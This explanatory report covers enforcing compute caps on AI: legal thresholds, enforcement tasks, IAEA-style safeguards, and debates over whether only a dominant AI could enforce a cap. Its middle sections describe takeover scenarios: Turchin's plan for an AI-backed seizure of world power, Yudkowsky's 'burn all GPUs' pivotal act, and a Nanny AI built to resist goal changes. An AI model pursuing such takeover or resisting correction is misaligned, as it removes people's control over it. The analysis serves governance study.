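# How Much Power It Takes to Enforce a Limit on AI Computing

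## What a compute cap is and what enforcing one involves

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much computation may go into training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on the size of the chip cluster used. People who propose caps mostly fear that AI systems beyond some level of ability could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and they want to prevent anyone from building such systems. They would limit computation because it is easier to measure than the ability of a system that nobody has built yet.

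### What a cap counts

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on billions of numerical settings. In training, a computer adjusts these settings little by little as it works through huge quantities of text and other data. Inference is running the finished system, for instance to answer a user's question. Both consist of arithmetic, and the size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic operations it involves. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

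A simple formula connects the two:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts commonly use as a unit of comparison, performs about 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) at the precision common in training. A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed would reach about 10^20 FLOP/s and perform 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. Real clusters run well below full speed, and at 40 percent the same job would take about nine and a half months. A thousand H100s would need more than thirty years even at full speed. A limit on training can therefore be enforced partly by counting chips, because a party with too few of them cannot reach the limit in any useful time.

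There is less agreement on which computations belong in the total. By convention, estimates of training compute cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act counts more, including refinement and the making of artificial training data. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes counting every computation that could have changed the model's output, tracing back until a person has significantly changed the input. The total for a small model that learned from a larger model's answers would then include the larger model's training compute, but trial models that people looked at and threw away would not count. An inspector applying this rule would need the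 model's history as well as the cluster's operating hours, which would make the job considerably harder.

### Why compute stands in for capability

The case for compute as a proxy rests on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how neural networks improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that a model's error at its training task falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, when developers increase its size, data and training compute. Developers have relied heavily on this pattern. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew some 350-million-fold in 13 years, according to figures the paper cites.

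Real-world ability, though, improves less smoothly than error at the training task. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could barely add or multiply, and the skill then appeared rather abruptly at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Others reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. If abilities do appear suddenly, the drafters of a cap cannot tell from the error curve where the dangerous level begins, so they have to leave a safety margin.

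Training compute is an imperfect proxy for how capable or dangerous a model is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that refinement and better prompting after training can be worth a fivefold increase in training compute, and that some methods are worth more than a twentyfold increase. A developer can also get better answers by using more compute for inference. Specialized models may need very little compute to be dangerous. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The compute needed for a given ability also falls as algorithms improve. Compute therefore seems a decent guide to which general-purpose models are strongest at a given moment, but a poor guide to narrow models or to comparisons across several years.

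### Why compute can be governed

Algorithms and data, the other inputs to AI, are even harder to control than chips because they are information, which can be copied at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues name four properties of chips that follow from their being physical objects or from the way the industry makes them.

Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Unlike talent, compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography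 machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator who can monitor those firms can therefore track most of the world's new AI chips from the source.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though in early 2024 they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. Training spread over many sites would also be harder to detect. Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing, since most data centers run AI work alongside other jobs. Learning that requires the owner's cooperation and raises privacy problems.

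### Caps that people have proposed

Aguirre's proposal is the most detailed of those with high caps. His example limits are 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. Exceeding either would be illegal until an international agreement lifted the cap. The US government would first ask companies to halt runs that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and makers of AI chips would have to build controls into their hardware. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

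In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines tamper-proof hardware limits, chip tracking and export controls. They are less committed to a number, but mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as figures that appear in regulatory proposals, where exceeding them brings closer scrutiny. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, would set its limit far below Aguirre's.

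A cap can also limit the share of its compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, that share drops from 66 to 20 percent, and companies log each job so that others can check. The difficulty for an enforcer is then establishing what the compute is used for, whereas under Aguirre's scheme it is establishing how large a run is.

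### Thresholds in law

Several laws already contain compute thresholds, but these trigger duties for developers and don't cap how much compute they may use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure for a reporting duty, which ended when President Trump revoked the order.

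None of these laws prohibits training a model above the compute threshold, even a hundred times above it, as long as the developer meets the law's requirements. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of its risk assessments and report serious incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

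The numbers are in dispute even for this modest purpose. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic now favors a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected days earlier that this threshold would burden smaller developers. He put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two men may have different companies' models in mind, but outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

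California's legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model, and one of the criteria it must weigh is whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model qualifies, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A reporting law can rely on companies' own figures for a while, but a cap can't, because a company or state that wants to exceed it has a strong incentive to underreport its computing.

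### The five tasks of enforcement

Enforcing a cap, in the broad sense of the word, breaks down into five tasks:

1. Count the declared chips. The inspecting body needs to know how many AI chips each party admits to having, of what type, and where they are. By the formula above, that count puts a ceiling on what those chips could train in a given time.
2. Check what the declared chips compute. A cluster large enough to break the cap may be serving millions of customers quite legally, and from outside the building the two uses can look much the same.
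3. Find undeclared chips. These may be smuggled or made in secret, or they may have vanished from the records after an honest sale.
4. Judge the evidence. Chips break, logs have gaps and satellite images are ambiguous. Someone has to decide whether a discrepancy is a mistake or a violation, and other parties have to believe the verdict.
5. Stop the violator. The means run from fines and court orders through a cutoff of chip supplies to, at the far end, sabotage or military force.

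Counting, checking and searching are forms of monitoring, which means collecting information. Judging is verification, and stopping the violator is enforcement in the narrow sense. Writers on the subject divide the work differently, which causes some confusion. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, use "enforcement" for both customer checks before a chip sale and fines after a violation, on the model of a tax office that withholds tax from wages and later collects what people still owe. Their scheme is useful for designing rules but less useful for asking how much power enforcement takes, because it puts checking a customer's identity in the same category as seizing a state's chips.

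### Capability, access and authority

An enforcer may have any of capability, access and authority. Capability is what it can work out or do with its own skill and equipment. Access is what others let it see. Authority is the right to give orders that others obey.

Recommendations that California's government published in November 2026 would divide authority, access and technical capability among different parties. Independent organizations would test powerful models throughout development, and state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The testers would bring technical capability and receive access to the models, but they could not order anything. The officials could order a shutdown only on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe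 or a serious risk of losing control, and a court could review the order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer would keep the ability to switch the model off and would have to demonstrate it in advance. All this needs new legislation, and for now the state has no such shutdown power.

Auditors can easily lose access to a company if they have no authority to demand it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. However skilled METR's staff may be, their skill doesn't entitle them to access. Aguirre's remote governor has the opposite problem. Its hardware stops unless it receives permission,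 so whoever holds the keys has both authority and the ability to enforce it, and could shut down every large cluster under the scheme.

The distinction matters for one argument against caps. Some writers claim that any AI able to enforce a cap worldwide would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to impose its will on all others. An enforcer with that much power could take access and authority by force. A weaker one would need others to grant them, through law or treaty, and would need someone stronger to act when a party refuses. California can use courts and police to make a company obey, but no comparable force exists to compel a nuclear-armed state that hides a cluster and turns inspectors away.

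The power needed to enforce a cap may well differ from task to task, and between a party that cooperates and one that does not. Some of the five tasks may need power comparable to the power the cap is meant to prevent, while others may need only competent inspectors, a right of entry and governments willing to act on what they find.

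## The argument that only a dominant AI could enforce a cap

The claim that policing AI takes overwhelming power predates the current proposals to cap compute. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) describes two camps that already existed. One wanted regulation to slow the development of human-level AI. The other replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some of its members pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Anyone who thought AI was dangerous and expected regulation to fail had a reason to consider having an AI do the policing.

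### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny*, proposed an AI that would delay the "Singularity", runaway growth of machine intelligence with an unpredictable outcome, while people worked out how to get a good one. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, presented the idea in an academic journal and allowed that such a system might also prevent the Singularity forever.

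Goertzel calls the Nanny mildly superhuman, though he has in mind a gap about as wide as the one between people and apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation. Its builders would give it fixed goals, including preventing technologies that threatened its work, avoiding anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.

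The case for building a Nanny rests mainly on doubts about human competence. Goertzel thinks nobody can halt technological progress, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that people will be less and less able to monitor what others are developing. He considers government regulators too slow and unsophisticated to keep up. When critics objected that installing a Nanny would take a world government, he more or less agreed. He said either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now, and he found both conceivable.

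Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then researchers at the institute that became MIRI, doubted that a Nanny would be any easier to make safe than the AI it was meant to delay. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, summarizes their view as being that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a "Friendly" AI. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, or getting an AI to reliably pursue what people want it to. A Nanny would raise this problem because it would have to judge correctly what most people would oppose, keep its goals intact for two centuries and accept correction, while controlling enough robots to resist it. Goertzel answers that an AI has no reason to abandon the goals its builders gave it, since greed and lust for power are features of human psychology. He admits that it might misread those goals, calls this a tough problem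 without a perfect solution, and asks whether the alternatives are any better.

### Turchin's AI police

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, took the objection seriously enough to drop the superhuman intelligence. Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, proposes a police force built from narrow AI, meaning systems that excel at particular jobs such as code-breaking or searching huge databases. His plan has four steps:

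1. Gain a decisive strategic advantage, and know that you have it.
2. Use it to take over the world.
3. Set up a global surveillance system, the AI police, to watch for unauthorized AI research and other global risks.
4. Ban advanced AI research, or let it advance slowly by some safe route.

Turchin thinks the likeliest place for this to start is an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, which has money, data and secrecy. Narrow AI might help such an agency locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, plant malware in their control systems or build better missiles and drones. The agency could then force the enemy to give in and accept inspections. He expects any such advantage to last a year at most. Afterwards, the police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without gaps, by identifying everyone capable of the banned research and putting monitoring instruments in every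 suitable laboratory.

Turchin says he doesn't recommend the plan. It would mean starting a war against the whole world without being sure of winning, and a side that overestimated its lead could bring on a world war. If it won, it might create a totalitarian world government. He would much prefer that countries set up a committee through the United Nations to prevent global risks, but he thinks this is unlikely unless a frightening event prompts it. He adds that even this committee would need AI police.

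In Turchin's plan, the AI takes over first because nobody has agreed to let the police in. If governments did agree, the plan would still include the police but would not need the takeover. Goertzel's cooperative route has the same implication. So the two writers who did most to describe an AI enforcer both allow for one that does not take over, although both still imagine surveillance on an enormous scale.

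### Yudkowsky and "burn all GPUs"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Points 4 to 9 are about the power needed to prevent that.

He first argues that time is limited. People can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training) are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. Building a weak, harmless system doesn't help, because it wouldn't stop the others.

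Somebody therefore has to use a powerful AI for what he calls a pivotal act, a single very large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His standard example is to burn all GPUs, using self-guided nanomachines to find them around the world. He doesn't advocate this. All the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss respectably, so he picked one that he could honestly disown. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power required, but he never names the easier act that would make it an overestimate, so readers can't check how mild it is.

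In point 7, Yudkowsky makes the often-quoted claim that there are "no pivotal weak acts". He argues that changing the world so that nobody can build an AGI takes a lot of power, so an AI that could do it would not be safe through weakness. He also argues that developers cannot build in the useful ability and leave out the dangerous ones, just as any method of driving that works for red cars also works for blue cars. They would therefore have to run a system capable of killing everybody and rely on having designed it not to.

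Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, objects that many people equate a pivotal act with deploying an AGI to take over the world, when the term means something much more specific. That is a fair point about the act itself, since burning GPUs is a narrow task. But anyone who can do it worldwide, against resistance, has power that is hard to limit.

### The argument in three premises

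None of these writers was discussing a compute cap of the kind now on offer, and none gives the argument in exactly this form. Applied to a cap, their reasoning comes to roughly the following:

1. A cap works only if it binds every actor able to break it, including strong actors that don't want to obey.
2. To bind an actor that is strong and unwilling, the enforcer must be able to overpower it.
3. An AI that can overpower every such actor could use the same power for almost anything else.

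If all three hold, an AI that enforces the cap would have the dominance the cap is meant to prevent. Nobody could safely switch it on before solving alignment, and by then the cap would have lost much of its purpose.

The premises don't show that the enforcer has to be an AI. Goertzel argues that it does because human regulators are incompetent. Yudkowsky argues that people who try to stop other people face opponents on roughly their own level, so neither side can overpower the other without something much stronger than both. Better tools might make regulators more competent, but they wouldn't end this parity if both sides had them.

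### Must a cap bind the unwilling?

A cap must at least bind every actor able to exceed it. Few can do so now, because a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for most of a year. Yudkowsky expects their number to grow as chips and algorithms improve, and a permanent cap would eventually have to bind actors with modest resources. A cap meant to last ten years would be easier to enforce.

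It is harder to say how unwilling the capable actors are. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favors arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. They say Chinese leaders know that American law would hold American companies to the rules, and expect to gain an edge by ignoring the rules themselves. They cite China's military investments and its ambition to control Taiwan. This evidence shows that the Chinese government wants to win, but not how it would view an AI that it, too, might be unable to control.

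A state can be unwilling to keep to a cap in several ways, which correspond to different games in game theory. If its leaders fear AI enough to prefer a common cap to any other outcome, they would break it only if they suspected others of doing so. This is a "stag hunt", and good monitoring might be enough to keep them compliant. If they would most like to be the only ones exceeding the cap, but still prefer a common cap to an open race, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and enforcement requires both monitoring and some penalty for cheating. If they prefer an open race to a common cap, the game is a "deadlock", and no inspection scheme will persuade them to accept the cap. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks similarly argues that verification can't create a mutual interest in restraint where none exists.

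*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the usual reasoning for arms control in the middle case. If each side can see what the other is doing, cheating brings no temporary advantage, because the other side notices and builds up its own arms. This reasoning applies poorly to AI if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, since a rival's matching build-up would not protect anyone from a system that kills everyone. The other side would have to respond before the forbidden run finished, which may be possible for runs that last months.

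The first premise is therefore true of capability, but it assumes without argument that leaders are unwilling. Their willingness depends on what they believe about the danger and about each other, and those beliefs can change.

### Does binding mean overpowering?

The premise is true for companies, but it doesn't show that enforcing a cap on them takes a dominant AI, since governments can already compel them without any AI. States are the difficult cases, especially nuclear-armed ones.

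States that couldn't overpower each other have submitted to checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University, keeps a database that covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance with arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Sixty-one of these belong to bilateral agreements, and in 58 of them the two parties inspect each other, according to Uppsala University's *Who Watches*. Even in multilateral agreements, the parties do the inspecting in 53 percent of cases, a body created by the treaty does it in 26 percent, and an outside body does it in 21 percent. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites in the last years of the Cold War, when each could have destroyed the other but not dictated terms to it.

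These figures cover only agreements that states chose to sign, so they leave out any government that refused all inspection. They also show who had the right to inspect, but not what happened when somebody cheated. They are good evidence that monitoring and verification don't require dominance, but weak evidence about whether stopping a violator does.

Even there, "overpower" seems too strong. An enforcer can bind an actor by withholding something it needs, and an actor without enough chips can't make a forbidden run, however determined it is. An enforcer can also deter cheating if it can inflict harm that outweighs the gain, which takes much less power than winning a war. Nuclear powers deter each other without one dominating the other. How well such pressure works against a state that already has the chips is a separate question. The premise is most plausible for a state that has them,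 hides them and doesn't care what the rest of the world does.

Burning all GPUs would take so much power mostly because the enforcer would be acting alone. The nanomachines would have no list of where the chips are, no permission to enter and no help from the owners, and they would have to destroy nearly all of the chips before anyone could react. If the owners declare their chips and let inspectors in, an inspector can find the chips and a technician can unplug them. The nanomachine example therefore illustrates the power needed to enforce a limit without access or authority.

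Some people have looked for ways to make the world safe without coercing anyone. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a commenter suggests using AGI to build fast-running emulations of human brains, then running thousands of copies of the best thinkers. This proposal might count against the idea that a pivotal act has to be an attack. But it wouldn't enforce a cap, and whoever owned the emulations would gain a great deal of power.

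### Could the enforcer do anything else it liked?

The systems that Goertzel and Yudkowsky describe could do more than enforce a cap. Machines that can find and melt every GPU on Earth could presumably melt other things, and an AI that controls the world's robots can use them for purposes other than policing.

However, the premise is about overpowering others, and dominance in one domain doesn't automatically bring the abilities needed for enforcement. Turchin notes that an AI able to win at nuclear strategy couldn't be used to police research, so its owners would have to invent something else quickly after their victory. Conversely, a program that compares chip serial numbers against sales records would help with enforcement but couldn't be used for conquest. How much an enforcer's power can be put to other uses depends on what it can observe and what it can physically control.

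A milder version of the premise doesn't depend on superhuman AI. Information that states collect to check compliance can also help them spy, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* explains, so even an honest inspection can make the inspected state less secure. This risk is a reason to limit what inspectors see, but not to expect that they will dominate the world.

The same worry applies to human institutions. In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), Otto Barten argues that regulation has to replace the pivotal act, because no leading lab seems to plan one. He adds that rules able to keep AI from unsafe actors could keep it from everyone. A reader replied that a regime strong enough to guarantee this permanently could also stifle dissidents or enrich its rulers, and that he couldn't picture an institution able to restrict AI and do nothing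 else. Barten expects democracy and free expression to survive, though some industries and researchers would lose some freedom, as happens under many other rules.

The disagreement is largely about scale and duration. The reader imagined centuries of surveillance thorough enough to prevent rebellion. A cap on clusters that draw tens of megawatts covers a limited number of industrial buildings, and its inspectors have no reason to enter private homes. If dangerous training ever fits on a few machines, the reader's fear will become much more realistic.

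### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He acknowledges that he states most of his disagreements without much argument. Two of them are directly relevant to enforcement.

His first complaint is that the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. Aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in many smaller ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow explosively. He thinks looking for one decisive act produces unrealistic stories about the future and a bad picture of what AI labs should do. He also doubts that an AI capable of decisive nanotechnology would arrive in a world otherwise like today's, because somewhat weaker systems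 would already have transformed research or caused more mundane disasters.

Christiano's other complaint concerns hard power. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI lab gains a decisive strategic advantage and then uses it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, how strongly governments would respond, and how toxic such a plan is.

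Christiano thus accepts something close to the third premise and uses it against the strategy. If the power to restrict computers is enough to rule, nobody else will calmly let a lab acquire it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to react the same way. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, they reason that major powers will treat a rival's approach to superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain) as a threat to their survival, and will sabotage it. Superintelligence might not bring dominance at once, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. It might provide a weapon that defeats every defense, but the comparison with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how immediate its effects would be. Even so, a threatened state might act before it knows how quickly dominance would follow.

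Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) argues against plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. In the discussion that followed, Critch adds that a project built for that purpose would spread fear among other labs and institutions long before it acted. A commenter replies that such a project would of course cause problems, but should be judged against the alternatives.

Christiano makes that comparison and argues that preferring a takeover to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about the details of policy. He sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to have that confidence. A worldwide restriction on computers would be a historically unusual success, but Christiano still thinks its chances are much better than those Yudkowsky gives human survival. Yudkowsky puts the chance of survival close to zero, so a policy with even a few percent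 chance of success would be much more likely.

Christiano agrees that "don't build powerful AI" is a difficult policy problem, because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to defect was smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID-19 made him less confident. His argument supports trying ordinary policy before conquest, but it doesn't show that ordinary policy will succeed.

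### Acts that don't need AI

People who repeat Yudkowsky's line about weak acts often leave out its condition. Point 7 is about acts for which a safely weak AI would be enough, "and yet also we can't just go do that right now" without one. This condition matters a great deal for treaties.

Without any help from AI, people could already carry out some of the acts that would stop anyone from building a world-destroying AI. Others might require an AI too weak to be dangerous, and the rest a dangerously powerful one. "No pivotal weak acts" means that the second group is empty. That could be true even if people were able to solve the problem themselves. A treaty that governments could sign and enforce with existing means wouldn't be a counterexample, because it wouldn't require AI.

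Differing definitions of "pivotal act" add to the confusion. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes the definition on Arbital, an online reference site, which covers actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. A treaty that saved humanity would surely qualify. But according to the explainer *What are “pivotal acts”?*, Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant acts involving powerful AI, which would exclude a treaty. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* avoids the problem by calling instead for a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each do part of the work. He concedes that this requires more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

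Yudkowsky rejected the option of acting without AI in a parenthetical remark, for a reason unrelated to the limits of weak AI. He wrote that people can't solve the problem now because other actors, who are about as strong as they are, don't want to be stopped. This is a judgment about politics in 2022, and it would no longer apply if the strongest of those actors changed their minds.

His point about the time limit has a similar exception. He wrote that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the disaster, unless progress in computer hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. He evidently didn't expect such a halt, but it is close to what a treaty could specify, and MIRI has since proposed one. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) presents a plan for an international body that would monitor AI development,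 enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research, so it covers software as well as hardware. Scher cites past arms control agreements as models and acknowledges that telling benign AI work from dangerous work would be hard.

The proposal doesn't contradict the 2022 essay, since it relies on the consent of governments, while the pivotal act relied on a machine that didn't need their consent. Yudkowsky hardly considers an in-between case, in which governments are willing to enforce a cap but can't check compliance well enough by hand, and a modest AI might make the checking good enough. Read literally, point 7 rules this out as a pivotal weak act. But his reason is that changing the world against opposition takes a lot of power, and here the governments would supply that power.

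## How nuclear safeguards detect diversion

Most proposals for an international AI inspectorate are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization. Its safeguards are checks that governments are keeping nuclear material out of weapons. The agency counts the nuclear material that states declare, checks how they use it, looks for anything they hide and assesses the evidence. It has no troops or police and cannot force its way into a building.

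The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gets its access from treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognized nuclear powers must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which gives the agency the right and the duty to verify all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. "Diversion" means taking such material out of peaceful use, typically to make a bomb.

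### What a state declares

When an agreement takes effect, the state sends the agency an initial report of its nuclear material. After that, plant operators keep ledgers, a national authority reports every change, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", accounting zones where the operator measures all nuclear material that enters or leaves.

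The parties under inspection do most of the daily work, and the IAEA acts more like an auditor. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) acknowledges that its results depend largely on how good the national accounting systems are and how well their staff cooperate. A state that wants to cheat can falsify its ledgers, so inspectors take their own measurements.

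How hard it is to detect diversion depends on the plant. At an ordinary power reactor, the material comes in fuel assemblies, long metal bundles with serial numbers, and an inspector can count them. In plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or extract plutonium from spent fuel, the material is a gas, a powder or a liquid. Some of it sticks to pipes and some goes out with the waste. Inspectors can't count material in these forms, so they rely on weighing and chemical analysis.

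### The balance equation

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator takes a physical inventory and closes the books:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the gap between the amount that should be there according to the records and the amount the operator finds. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, MUF is almost never exactly zero, because every term in the equation carries some measurement error. It can be negative, which means the operator found more material than the records account for.

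Inspectors therefore have to decide whether a gap is too large to be an error. The agency statistically evaluates every such plant that holds or processes more than one "significant quantity" in the period. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The agency also has a timeliness goal, which is how soon it wants to detect that such an amount has gone missing.

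| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. Separated plutonium takes days or weeks. Spent fuel takes longer because it is intensely radioactive and needs chemical processing first, as does low-enriched uranium because it needs further enrichment. The quantities allow for losses in manufacturing, so the figure for plutonium is higher than the about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less.

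### What measurement error does to the goal

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium. If a plant handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and the fuel is 1 percent plutonium, then 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, or a thousand significant quantities, pass through it each year.

The agency usually assumes that the error in the yearly balance at such plants has a standard deviation of about 1 percent of throughput. Here that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If the agency accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it should raise an alarm when MUF exceeds 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. If someone takes 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, the expected MUF rises from zero to 8 kilograms, and the chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to about 6 percent. A loss would have to reach about 3.3 standard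 deviations, which is 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of causing an alarm.

Balancing the accounts more often lets inspectors detect smaller losses. A monthly balance would cover 667 kilograms. If the error stays at 1 percent, the standard deviation would be 6.7 kilograms, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would fall to about 22 kilograms. That is still enough for nearly three bombs, and someone who took less than a kilogram a month would probably escape notice.

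So accountancy cannot meet the agency's goal at a large plant of this kind. It works much better at small plants, and at reactors where inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies. At large plants the agency has to add other methods, and it also keeps people and equipment nearby. It jointly runs a laboratory at Rokkasho so that samples don't have to travel to Austria.

### Seals, cameras and design checks

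If inspectors have measured a container once and can show that nobody has opened it since, they don't need to measure it again. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". A seal on a cask of spent fuel reveals a break-in, though it doesn't prevent one. Inspectors had to send older metal seals back to headquarters for checking, but they can check newer ones on the spot. Some storage halls have laser curtains that register anyone entering, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately.

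Cameras record what happens between inspectors' visits, and many instruments send their data to headquarters or a regional office. The IAEA reports that its digital surveillance, measuring systems and electronic seals were available more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025. Inspectors still have to review the pictures. The agency has authorized deep-learning software to do part of that work at seven facilities in Canada, where it substantially reduces the hours they spend on it.

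The agency also checks whether nuclear plants match their designs. A state has to submit a plant's design, and inspectors visit during and after construction. They look for things like an extra pipe through which material could leave without passing a measuring point. These are much easier to find while the walls are still open, so the agency tries to get involved at the design stage.

The weakness of all these methods is that they apply only to places the state has declared. Even with perfect ledgers, seals and cameras at one plant, inspectors would learn nothing about a second plant they didn't know existed.

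### Iraq before 1991

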